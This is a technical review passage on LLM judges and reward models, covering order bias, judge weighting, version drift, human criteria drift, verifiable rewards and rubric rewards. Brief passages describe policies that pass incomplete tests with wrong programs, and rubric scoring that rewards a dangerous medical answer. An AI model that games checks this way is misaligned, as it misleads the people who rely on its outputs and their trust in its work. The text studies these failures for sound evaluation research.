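*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench in LongJudgeBench, a collection of tests with long responses. The results show how newer judges perform, but they aren't independent evidence about creative writing because they use WritingPreferenceBench's labels. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders.

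A pair on which the judge changes its verdict when the order changes counts as half right. If a share $f$ of verdicts change and the overall accuracy is $a$, the accuracy on the remaining pairs is

$$\frac{a - f/2}{1-f}$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to Chen and colleagues' figures. It assumes that every comparison produced a usable verdict.

| Judge | Accuracy | Verdicts that changed with the order | Accuracy on the other pairs |
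|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 61.6% | 16.0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% | 78.7% | 55% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6 have similar accuracy for different reasons. DeepSeek's verdict depended on the order in most pairs, but it agreed with the annotators on 72% of the rest. That figure comes from only about 100 pairs, so the true value could easily be nine points higher or lower. Kimi hardly ever changed its verdict when the order changed, but it agreed with the annotators only slightly more than half the time. Averaging over both orders would remove most of DeepSeek's problem but not Kimi's, because Kimi has consistent preferences that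 differ from the annotators'.

Pairs can be difficult to judge even when there is a correct answer. LongJudgeBench also tests whether judges can tell if a long chain of reasoning ends in the correct answer, using cases on which strong models had disagreed. The judges were right 55% of the time without the correct answer to refer to, slightly less often than on creative writing, and 82% of the time with it. A poem has no correct answer to refer to, and giving judges written criteria instead left their average accuracy on creative writing at 58%, although it raised their accuracy on one set of research reports from 55% to 71%.

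An accuracy of 58% is much less useful for training than one of 73%. If the judge's standard and people's standard both follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, they agree on a share

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

of random pairs. Agreement of 73% corresponds to a correlation of 0.66, and 58% to only 0.25. The true gain is proportional to this correlation, so the same amount of optimisation would improve the writing a little over a third as much. This is only a rough guide, since the benchmark pairs aren't random and noise in the human labels lowers both figures.

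### Fifteen million votes

A larger reward model or more training data might close the gap. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested both in *WorldPM*, using about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers. They trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on three kinds of test as the training data grew.

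The loss fell steadily for all three model sizes on adversarial tests, which pair a good answer with a polished one that is wrong or off-topic. On objective tests such as mathematics and programming, the largest model's loss fell on every test, while the smallest model's fell on none. On subjective tests, the loss soon levelled off or rose for every size, and the 72-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 7-billion-parameter one.

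The subjective tests used three sources of labels: votes from Arena, trained human annotators and GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suspected that style was hiding an improvement in their reward models, which relied less on length and formatting as training went on. Early in training, the models were right on 82% of the pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. Accuracy on the second group then rose steadily while accuracy on the first held up. If a test's human or AI labellers favour long answers, a reward model that stops relying on length may score lower even as it improves in other ways.

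To check this, the researchers predicted each test label from the reward model's score difference $D$ and four differences in style $Z$ (length and the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages). They fitted the weights α and β in

$$R = \alpha D + \beta Z$$

to the test labels, so that each reward model got the best possible help from style. They then compared the loss with and without the style term. With it, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on the Arena votes and the trained annotators' labels, though still slightly worse on GPT-4's. Style had therefore hidden some of the benefit of a larger model.

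Even after correcting for style, more training data brought no improvement, and Wang and colleagues call the reason an open question. They suspect that forum users and the labellers in the tests also differ in ways other than style. Style can't be the whole explanation, because the loss on the trained annotators' labels was just as flat, and correcting for style hardly changed those results.

The loss may stop improving partly because it has little room to fall. If 70% of people prefer one response in every pair, a perfect reward model gives that response a probability of 70%, and its loss is 0.61, compared with 0.69 for guessing. On a test with right answers, the loss can fall almost to zero. A reward model can also do worse by becoming more confident. If it gives the popular response a probability of 90%, its loss is 0.76. Overconfidence could explain why the loss sometimes rose, but not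 why it stayed flat in the style analysis, where fitting α corrects the scale of the scores.

The forum data helped a little when the researchers trained further on ordinary preference datasets. The table shows the style-corrected accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter reward model after this training.

| Further training data | Arena votes, without and with forum data | Mathematics, without and with forum data |
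|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 64.8% and 66.7% | 69.9% and 77.2% |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 65.1% and 66.9% | 72.8% and 78.2% |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 68.1% and 68.9% | 79.4% and 83.0% |

Training on fifteen million forum votes raised accuracy by four to seven points on mathematics but by at most two on Arena votes. In an earlier comparison with equal amounts of data, a reward model trained only on the mathematics section of StackExchange predicted Arena votes as well as one trained on the whole site (62.9% against 62.8%). A reward model seems to learn from forum votes what makes a good answer in general, which it can learn from almost any topic, but not much about taste.

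The point at which progress seems to stop also depends on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues used their reward models to choose the best of 256 responses and had AI judges compare the results on two benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after 0.6 million training pairs. On Arena Hard, whose instructions ask for concise answers, it kept improving until 10 million.

### What judges notice and what they value

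Two judges can disagree because they see different qualities in the responses or because they weigh the same qualities differently. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) tried to separate these causes using 21 judges with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters and 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. Each judge chose the better response in every pair, then answered separate questions about which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, humour or factual accuracy. The judges answered each attribute question twice, with the order of the responses swapped, which took 182.7 million queries.

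The researchers left two small judges with severe order bias out of the main analysis. When two of the other 19 judges preferred different responses, they still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they preferred the same one. For one pair of responses about home workouts, 8 judges preferred response A and 11 preferred B. All 19 rated B more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable answer rated A more insightful.

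The 85.9% agreement counts only comparisons in which both judges gave a definite answer and kept it when the order changed, which was 22% of the total for pairs with different winners. With a single reading in one order, agreement fell to 69.5%. When Cao and colleagues counted "no clear difference" as a third possible answer, the judges agreed less about attributes than about the winner (0.43 against 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Judges therefore mostly agree when both see a clear difference, but they often disagree about whether there is one.

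Judges also agreed less on some of the attributes that matter most. When they chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate in 64% of stable comparisons and on which had the more correct final answer in 66%, compared with 92% for harmfulness. Some of what looks like a difference in taste must be disagreement about facts, which better information could settle.

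To measure what each judge values, Cao and colleagues predicted its choice of winner from its own attribute readings:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(b + w_1 d_1 + \dots + w_{87} d_{87})$$

Here $d_k$ is 1 if A has more of attribute $k$, −1 if B does, and 0 if the reading is unclear. $w_k$ is the weight given to that attribute, $b$ is a constant, and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. Suppose A is more insightful and B is more specific. With $b$ at zero, a judge that gives insight a weight of 1 and specificity a weight of 0.6 chooses A with a probability of 60%. A judge with these weights swapped chooses B with the same probability, even though both judges agree on which response is more insightful and which is more specific.

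Each judge was consistent in how much weight it gave to qualities such as correctness and empathy, but the weights differed between judges. For each judge, weights estimated from two halves of the data had a correlation of at least 0.91, while the average correlation between two different judges was 0.61. Even models from the same developer differed. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma-3-27B gave more to empathy than to correctness.

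Differences in how judges weigh attributes explain only part of their disagreement. When two judges shared at least 20 stable attribute readings and agreed on all of them, they still chose different winners in 14.5% of cases, compared with 26% in the whole collection. The selected cases were probably clearer than average, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to shared readings, but differences in what judges notice may explain some of the disagreement. The fitted weights also predicted a judge's choices only 82% of the time.

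People may also agree more often on attributes than on the winner. Seven raters agreed on the winner in 58% of comparisons and on attributes in 93%. This study is more an illustration than a measurement, because it had only 21 pairs on which models had disagreed, plus two for comparison. The researchers also chose pairs whose differences were easy to inspect, and they asked about only two or three attributes for each.

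### Fitting the judge to a group of people

If judges mostly differ in what they value, a developer can keep a judge's attribute readings and change only how much weight each attribute gets. Cao and colleagues fitted new weights for each dataset on three quarters of its labels and tested them on the rest. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved.

Not all of this gain reflects closer agreement with people. The labels came from human preferences in nine of the 17 datasets and from AI preferences in two. The other six were benchmarks with their own labels. One of these, RM-Bench, had an unusually large gain because its pairs differ so clearly in style that attribute readings almost reveal the label. Without it, the average gain was 3.99 points.

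Reweighting needs few labels. With 256 per dataset, it raised Qwen3.5-4B from 63.8% to 67.8%, while fine-tuning the judge on the same labels raised it to 65.7%. Reweighting also did better than fine-tuning for the other three judges in this comparison. With only 32 labels, reweighting made two of the four judges slightly worse.

Fine-tuning overtook reweighting for three of the four judges when it used all the training data, about 2,000 labels per dataset. For Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuning reached 72.9% and reweighting 69.5%. A judge can therefore learn something from more examples that a fixed set of weights doesn't capture. Cao and colleagues suggest that the importance of an attribute may depend on the question.

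The new weights suit only the dataset that supplied the labels. The preferred responses tended to be wordier than the rejected ones in one dataset and less wordy in another, so no single set of weights would suit both. A developer still has to decide whose preferences the judge should follow.

### A second person as the standard

An AI judge can replace a human labeller if it matches a person about as often as another person would. Some of the 2026 evidence suggests that good judges can match people this often.

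The clearest case is the experiment on persuasive arguments in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, where a language model matched the majority's view on 72% of pairs. If every pair was equally contentious, a typical individual would have matched the majority on about 67%.

Results on general assistant tasks support the same conclusion. Without any reweighting, the best judge in Cao and colleagues' study, Kimi-K3, matched 72.7% of the labels across the 17 datasets. Two people typically agree on two thirds to three quarters of such pairs. The comparison is loose because the human figures come from different pairs and some of the 17 datasets have right answers.

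The evidence from creative writing is less favourable, but it doesn't refute the claim. Ying and colleagues give no figure for how often a new annotator would match their labels. If that figure were 65%, the best prompted judges would already match the labels as often as a person does. The real figure is probably higher, because the annotators shared eight hours of training and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. Nobody can tell how far below human level the judges are until new people label the same pairs.

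Even an AI judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with one another could replace only one human labeller, not a hundred, because collecting more of its labels would not remove its systematic errors.

### Experts who differ from their own criteria

Even experts score the same work very differently. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama 3.1 8B imitate nine experts, one at a time. The experts, from language-technology research and the IT industry, had scored business proposals for qualities such as innovativeness, technical validity and market size. The researchers counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

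Without any information about the expert, the model matched one expert's scores 34% of the time and another's 2%. Fine-tuning on a small number of each expert's own scores narrowed the range to 22–46%. The model was small and the test sets probably were too (the lowest result, 2.33%, is 1 out of 43), so the exact figures matter less than the spread between experts.

Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to describe how they assign scores. They then used model editing, which changes selected weights inside a model, to build in either the expert's professional background or the background plus the stated criteria. Adding the criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by as much as 13 points, and raised it for only one. Examples of the expert's reasoning didn't help either.

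One explanation is that experts rely on knowledge they can't easily put into words. Another is that they filled in the questionnaire after scoring, so their answers may not describe how they actually judged. Model editing may also be a poor way to teach a model a rule. Whatever the cause, a developer who writes an expert's stated criteria into an AI judge's instructions should test the judge on examples the expert has labelled, because it may not reproduce the expert's choices.

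People don't always repeat their own choices, which also limits how closely any judge can match them. In the small experiment described earlier, participants who saw the same pairs three days later repeated 68% of their choices. If participants had settled preferences but occasionally slipped when choosing, a judge that knew all those preferences would still match only about 80% of individual choices. A developer who kept adjusting the judge to exceed 80% would be fitting it to the participants' slips.

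When experts have different standards, an AI judge may also agree poorly with their pooled label but quite well with some of them individually. Detecting this requires each expert's individual scores.

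## Whether preference labels change over time

Replacing an AI judge with a newer version can change many of its verdicts on the same responses. People's standards change too, although their choices between two answers seem steadier than their views on whether an answer is good enough. Either change can look like a plateau, because scores may stay flat if the judge becomes stricter while the responses improve.

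### Three problems called drift

Researchers use the word "drift" for three different problems. A judge may give a different answer when asked the same question again, a new version of the judge may prefer different responses, or an unchanged judge may meet responses unlike those on which developers tested it. Label drift, as defined here, means only that a changed judge prefers a different response from the same pair. A developer can tell the problems apart by changing one thing at a time:

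| Judge | Responses | What to look for | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same version, run again | Same | Verdicts that change | Inconsistency |
| New version | Same | More changed verdicts than on a repeat run | Label drift |
| Same version | New, with fresh human labels | Lower agreement with people | Unfamiliar responses |

The repeat run shows how many changes to expect by chance. Suppose a judge repeats its own verdict on 96% of pairs, and its successor agrees with it on 90%. The formula used earlier for response order implies that the new version has reversed about 6.5% of the verdicts, and that the remaining disagreements are due to chance. With a sample of 500 pairs, the 90% has a standard error of 1.3 points, so the developer could detect a change of this size but not a much smaller one.

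In self-rewarding loops, the model being trained is also the judge, so the judge changes every round. In other setups, the judge usually changes because a developer switches to a newer model or a provider updates the old one.

### When a new version replaces the old judge

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common assumption that newer judges are harsher. They compared three pairs of successive open models, keeping each model's exact weights fixed. The judges scored research proposals from a set of 348 drawn from machine learning conference submissions that human reviewers had already assessed. The researchers set aside 48 proposals, including some with known flaws, as a test set, and the table shows results for the other 300.

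| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average score, in standard deviations | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter (may be chance) | 0.45 more lenient |
| Rank correlation between the versions | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Share of the top 30% that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |

Newer judges were therefore not generally harsher. Some of the turnover in the top 30% was noise. Two runs of the same version had a rank correlation between 0.68 and 0.82 for most models, but only 0.34 for Mistral 3.1. Changing versions produced more turnover than repeating a run, by 12 points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

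Gemma thus had the largest real change in ranking, although its average score hardly moved. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on those they had rated highest. It was also much better than Gemma 3 at separating sound from flawed proposals in the test set, so some of the changed verdicts were probably improvements.

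Mistral 3.2 failed differently, giving 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, and it listed more defects in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. Rewording the instructions restored some of the spread in its scores. Its scores did separate good work from bad on 48 examples of code review. A judge that works well on one kind of material may therefore be almost useless on another, even though its weights haven't changed.

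The paper's subtitle is "The Instrument Changed, Not the Standard". The instrument is the judge, and the standard is what counts as a good proposal. Zhang and Yang describe a judge version $v$ as a function that turns a proposal $x$ into a score:

$$s_v(x) = g_v\big(w_v \cdot z(x) + b_v\big)$$

$z(x)$ is a list of assessments on criteria such as soundness and novelty, $w_v$ contains the weight of each criterion, and $b_v$ is the judge's general leniency. The function $g_v$ converts the total into a score. A new version of the judge can change the leniency, which moves every score in the same direction, or the weights, which changes the ranking. It can also flatten $g_v$, so that good and bad proposals get nearly the same score, as with Mistral 3.2. None of these changes is evidence that a proposal has become better or worse.

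The two versions might also have differed in what they knew about the topics. To test this, the researchers gave both versions the same list of facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap in average score by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance, and irrelevant facts narrowed it at least as much. The test doesn't rule out a difference in knowledge, because the facts covered only about 5% of the weaknesses that reviewers identified.

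Commercial models can change by more. GPT-5.5 scored the proposals 0.73 standard deviations lower than GPT-5.4 did. If a developer switched to a judge that scored this much lower partway through training, responses that had improved by half a standard deviation would seem to have got worse by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

### From scores to preference labels

Zhang and Yang measured absolute scores, whereas a preference label depends only on which of two responses scores higher. The label therefore stays the same if general leniency changes, but it can reverse if the weights change.

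The rank correlations give a rough idea of how many labels would change. Without ties, a Kendall correlation of $\tau$ means that a share $(1-\tau)/2$ of pairs switched order. That share is 19% for Qwen and 25% for Gemma, compared with 9% to 16% for most versions when the same version was run twice. These figures may not carry over to preference data, because they come from pairs of proposals on different subjects rather than two responses to one prompt.

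Tests on actual preference pairs have mostly compared accuracy. Yang and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy between successive releases of MiniMax M2 on any of three sets of pairs, and the largest difference was 2.2 points. But two equally accurate versions can still produce different labels. If each is wrong on 25% of pairs, they could disagree on anywhere from none to half of all pairs, depending on how many of their mistakes overlap.

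The judges in *JudgeProfile* agreed on about 74% of pairs, so replacing one with another would reverse about 26,000 labels in a dataset of 100,000. Those judges were different models, many from different developers, and successive versions of one model may agree more often. Labels from two judges contradict each other wherever the judges consistently disagree, so mixing them has the same drawback as pooling human and AI labels.

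### Telling a changed judge from a changed policy

When the average score of a model's responses falls, the model may have got worse or the judge may have changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell which happened. The developer keeps a fixed set of responses with human scores and has the current judge re-score some of them at regular intervals. Changes to the model can't affect these responses, so a lasting change in their scores suggests that the judge has changed.

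Li used Gemini models to score about 1,500 assistant responses and 1,500 summaries of Reddit posts. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised most of the average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li calls this a version update, although Pro and Flash are also different tiers of model. Stricter scoring instructions had a larger effect with the same model, lowering average scores by up to 0.15 for the responses and 0.23 for the summaries. A developer who wants stable labels therefore has to keep both the model and the instructions fixed.

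Checking for a change after every new score creates a statistical problem, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. In Li's simulations, a conventional test repeated in this way raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on the assistant responses. Li instead uses a sequence of bets that the judge has changed. The stake starts at 1, and each re-scored response multiplies it by

$$1 + \lambda\,(q_0 - g)$$

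Here $g$ is the gap between the judge's score and the human one, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $q_0$ is the average of $g$ at the start. The size of the bet, $\lambda$, depends only on earlier scores. If the judge hasn't changed, the stake isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Li runs ten such sequences on the assistant responses, one for rising and one for falling scores on each of five qualities. The total chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 10%, however often the developer checks.

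The method detected the Gemini change in all 60 simulated runs on assistant responses and in 50 of 60 on summaries when it used 200 fixed responses and re-scored one of them for every five new responses. Detection typically took about 500 new responses. With only 50 fixed responses and one re-scored for every 20 new ones, the method detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

The method tracks average scores, which is a weakness for preference training. A judge that becomes harsher on some responses and more lenient on others could reverse many labels without changing the average, much as Gemma did. A developer monitoring preference labels should have the judge compare the same pairs again and count the reversed verdicts.

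### Rising standards among people

People can change their standards too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes cast on Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters saw answers from two anonymous models and could choose one, call a tie or say both were bad. The study included only models with fixed versions, such as dated releases and open models, but the prompts and answers varied because each voter wrote a new prompt.

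For the same two models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, from an average of 17%. The share rose for all fourteen pairs of models that had at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Voters' choices between the two answers were steadier. When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often in August as in January, and any change was at most about two percentage points. The evidence from 2023 is less clear. The stronger model's share fell by up to nine points, but there were relatively few votes.

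Across the whole site, models improved a great deal between May 2023 and August 2024. The average model at the end of that period would be expected to score about 78% against the average model at the start. But voters' standards also rose, so the share of votes calling both answers bad barely changed, from 19.4% to 20.6%. A developer who tracked only this share would have seen no improvement.

Chen and colleagues checked several other explanations:

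- **Harder prompts.** Adjusting for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts lowered the monthly rise only from 1.71 to 1.63 points. For easy English prompts, it was 1.30.
- **Hidden changes to the models.** Companies may have changed the settings of a supposedly fixed model. Among models whose answers stayed about the same length, the rise was still 1.16 points.
- **A redesigned voting page.** Within the periods between changes to the page, the rise was between 1.03 and 2.61 points, depending on which changes the researchers counted.
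- **Different voters.** The rise was 1.90 points for the same voter over time and 2.30 for the same voter judging the same two models. The log identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people.

Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher, even on their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues suggest that people had come to expect more as AI in general improved. This is plausible, but the average quality of the models on Arena rose almost in a straight line, so anything else that grew steadily during those months would fit the data equally well. The votes also don't reveal whether people raised their standards or just read more carefully.

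These results suggest that combining preference labels from different years is safer when the labels are choices between two responses than when they are ratings such as a thumbs-up. Individual labels could still have changed. For example, voters could have come to prefer shorter answers, which might have helped the stronger model in some pairs and hurt it in others.

### Criteria that change during grading

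People can change their criteria within a single session. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for this, based on a study of nine developers who graded a model's attempts to extract names from tweets. Five of them added criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of these developers at first failed any answer containing something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns. One developer gave a bad grade to an output they didn't consider bad, to be consistent with earlier grades, so labels can stay consistent even when the grader has changed their mind.

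Later studies found similar behaviour. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a participant who was scoring medical cases added the patient's age as a criterion after noticing that blood loss is more serious in children. The participant had probably already cared about age but hadn't thought to list it. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that language models also changed their criteria after seeing outputs, and raises the question of whether such changes are genuine or just reactions to the particular examples. To test this, researchers could show two groups the same outputs in different orders and then have both groups grade everything again. If the changes are genuine refinements, the two groups' criteria should become more similar.

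Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which could easily be chance. Individual changes were often much larger, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The relative importance the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility stayed about the same. Despite the paper's title, these results are better evidence that people are inconsistent than that their standards moved in one direction.

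Zhang and colleagues also used the first set of ratings to tune a system that selects AI-generated ideas. The ideas it then chose seemed better than the earlier ones, but the gain disappeared after a correction for changes in how participants rated the repeated idea. The correction relied on one idea per person, and the average change it removed was uncertain.

### Whether subjective tasks drift more

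None of these studies shows more label drift on subjective tasks than on objective ones, but none tested this directly. There is reason to expect more drift on subjective tasks, because two responses often have similar overall merit, so a small change in how a judge weighs different qualities can reverse the verdict. On an objective task, such as comparing a correct proof with an incorrect one, the same change should not affect which response wins.

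The closest evidence is Li's comparison of two Gemini judges. The table shows how often the judges gave the same score for each quality and how closely their scores correlated.

| Material | Quality | Same score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant responses | Correctness | 70% | 0.86 |
| Assistant responses | Helpfulness | 64% | 0.88 |
| Assistant responses | Coherence | 83% | 0.76 |
| Assistant responses | Complexity | 73% | 0.59 |
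| Assistant responses | Verbosity | 63% | 0.46 |
| Summaries | Accuracy | 84% | 0.91 |
| Summaries | Coverage | 66% | 0.87 |
| Summaries | Coherence | 79% | 0.81 |
| Summaries | Overall quality | 70% | 0.89 |

For summaries, the judges agreed most on accuracy, the most objective of the four qualities. For assistant responses, they gave the same score more often for coherence than for correctness. Their scores for helpfulness, which is fairly subjective, were as closely correlated as those for correctness. These figures also include each judge's ordinary inconsistency, which can't be separated out because Li doesn't report how often a judge gave the same score when rating the same text again.

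A proper test would have two versions of a judge each compare the same pairs of responses more than once, on both kinds of task. The pairs would need to be about equally hard to judge, or the experiment would measure how close the responses were instead of how subjective the task was.

### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to use one exact version of the judge throughout. Open models are best for this, because a provider can withdraw a hosted one. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers record the judge's version, the date they used it and any changes they made to the criteria after testing. If the judge is proprietary, they should also say whether an open alternative is available. Fixing the version prevents label drift, but it preserves the judge's existing errors and doesn't help when the policy begins to write unfamiliar responses.

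If the judge has to change, the developer can first run the new version on a fixed sample. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls to the judge, with three checks in order:

1. If the new judge gives most items the same score or can't separate good from bad, don't use it.
2. If the ranking changes more than it does between repeat runs, have the new judge re-score the old material, or keep the old judge.
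3. If only the general level of the scores has moved, adjust the scores.

Re-scoring preference data means labelling the old pairs again. Zhang and Yang chose the exact thresholds after seeing much of their data, though the audit later produced a sensible diagnosis for two pairs of commercial models.

A fixed sample can also correct for changes in human standards. For each model, Chen and colleagues used other models' pairs to estimate the monthly change in "both are bad" votes, then subtracted that change from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Fixed prompts and answers would allow a stricter correction, because voters would judge the same text each time.

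Developers still need new human labels because the policy's responses keep changing. Each new batch should also include some previously labeled pairs of responses, to check whether people's judgments have changed. If they have, the old labels no longer reflect what people want, and developers have to decide whether the policy should follow the old judgments or the new ones.

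## Replacing overall preferences with rubrics and checkable answers

Some tasks need no preference labels because a program can check whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. Rubrics are meant to bring some of this precision to tasks such as medical advice or creative writing. Training with rubrics has produced gains, but someone still has to choose the criteria, and models can learn to satisfy them without giving better answers.

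### Rewards from a checked answer

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program gives each response a reward of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. There is no reward model. The experiments in this section mostly update the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the policy writes several responses to each prompt. The update depends on how far each response's reward $r_i$ lies from the group's average:

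$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of 16 responses are correct, each correct one gets 1.7 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one gets −0.6 and becomes less likely. If all 16 are wrong, the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. A policy that solves a problem 1% of the time fails all 16 attempts 85% of the time, so RLVR can stall on problems that are much too hard.

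Checking answers removes two of the earlier limits, because the check doesn't favour long or flattering responses and will give the same result next year. But a test can still be incomplete. Suppose that 20% of a policy's programs are correct, 4% are wrong but pass the tests, and the rest fail. KL-penalised training raises the odds of all passing programs by the same factor, so as the pass rate approaches 100%, the share of correct programs levels off at 83%. It could be lower if the policy finds new ways to pass with wrong programs. In the earlier experiment that rewarded a model for passing two simple tests, people approved of more programs after training, although correctness had hardly changed.

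Checking only the final answer also ignores how the model reached it. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning even when the final answer is correct. It also cites work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone.

The main restriction on RLVR is that it is useful only where a verifiable correct answer exists (*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, 2026). For example, it can't be used to reward a policy for writing the kinder of two condolence letters.

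### How a rubric becomes a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a verifiable reward as a rubric with a single criterion. A longer rubric lists several things that a good response to a particular prompt should do. Turning such a rubric into a reward takes three steps.

First, someone writes the criteria. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, experts wrote them and gave each a weight from −10 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, based on a reference answer. Next, an AI judge decides whether the response meets each criterion. Finally, a formula combines the verdicts:

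$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues used weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

One of their prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The table applies the rubric to two hypothetical responses, one that calculates 780 in detail and recommends giving all of it, and one that says only "about 150".

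| Criterion | Weight | Detailed, dangerous response | Short, safe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | No | No |
| Shows the steps, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | Half | No |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the base deficit (a measure of acidity) | 0.3 | No | No |
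| Avoids the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No | Yes |

The safe response scores 1.9 out of 5.3, or 36%. A strict judge gives the dangerous response 32%, but a lenient judge who gives full credit for the half-met criterion gives it 45%. Training would then favour the dangerous response.

Weighted sums cause part of this problem, because points for easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) considers grouping criteria so that a response earns credit only if it meets all of them. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score from 1 to 10. This did slightly better than the weighted sum, but it leaves the weighting to the judge.

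### Training experiments on open-ended tasks

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They tested it on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts. Every method in the table except the first used GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as judge.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
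| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

Compared with a plain overall score, a rubric or a reference answer alone added about 8 points, and the two together added 12. Much of the best method's benefit therefore came from giving the judge information about the right answer. The test also favours rubric training because it uses rubrics to score responses. The relative gain of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions is more independent evidence, but the evaluation didn't include people's preferences between the models' answers.

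In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research plans. Another model extracted research goals from published papers, along with ten grading criteria for each goal. A frozen copy of the Qwen model from before this training graded the plans. Grading was easier than planning because only the grader could see the criteria. A plan met a criterion only if the relevant part also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws.

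Twenty-five machine learning experts then compared plans written for 100 goals before and after training. Three experts judged each pair and had 45 minutes per comparison.

| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better meets the stated requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which is more thorough and sound? | 72.5% |
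| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

The average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. This is good evidence that rubric training can produce answers people prefer, even without a stronger model as judge. But the baseline was the untrained model, so the experiment doesn't show that rubrics work better than preference labels.

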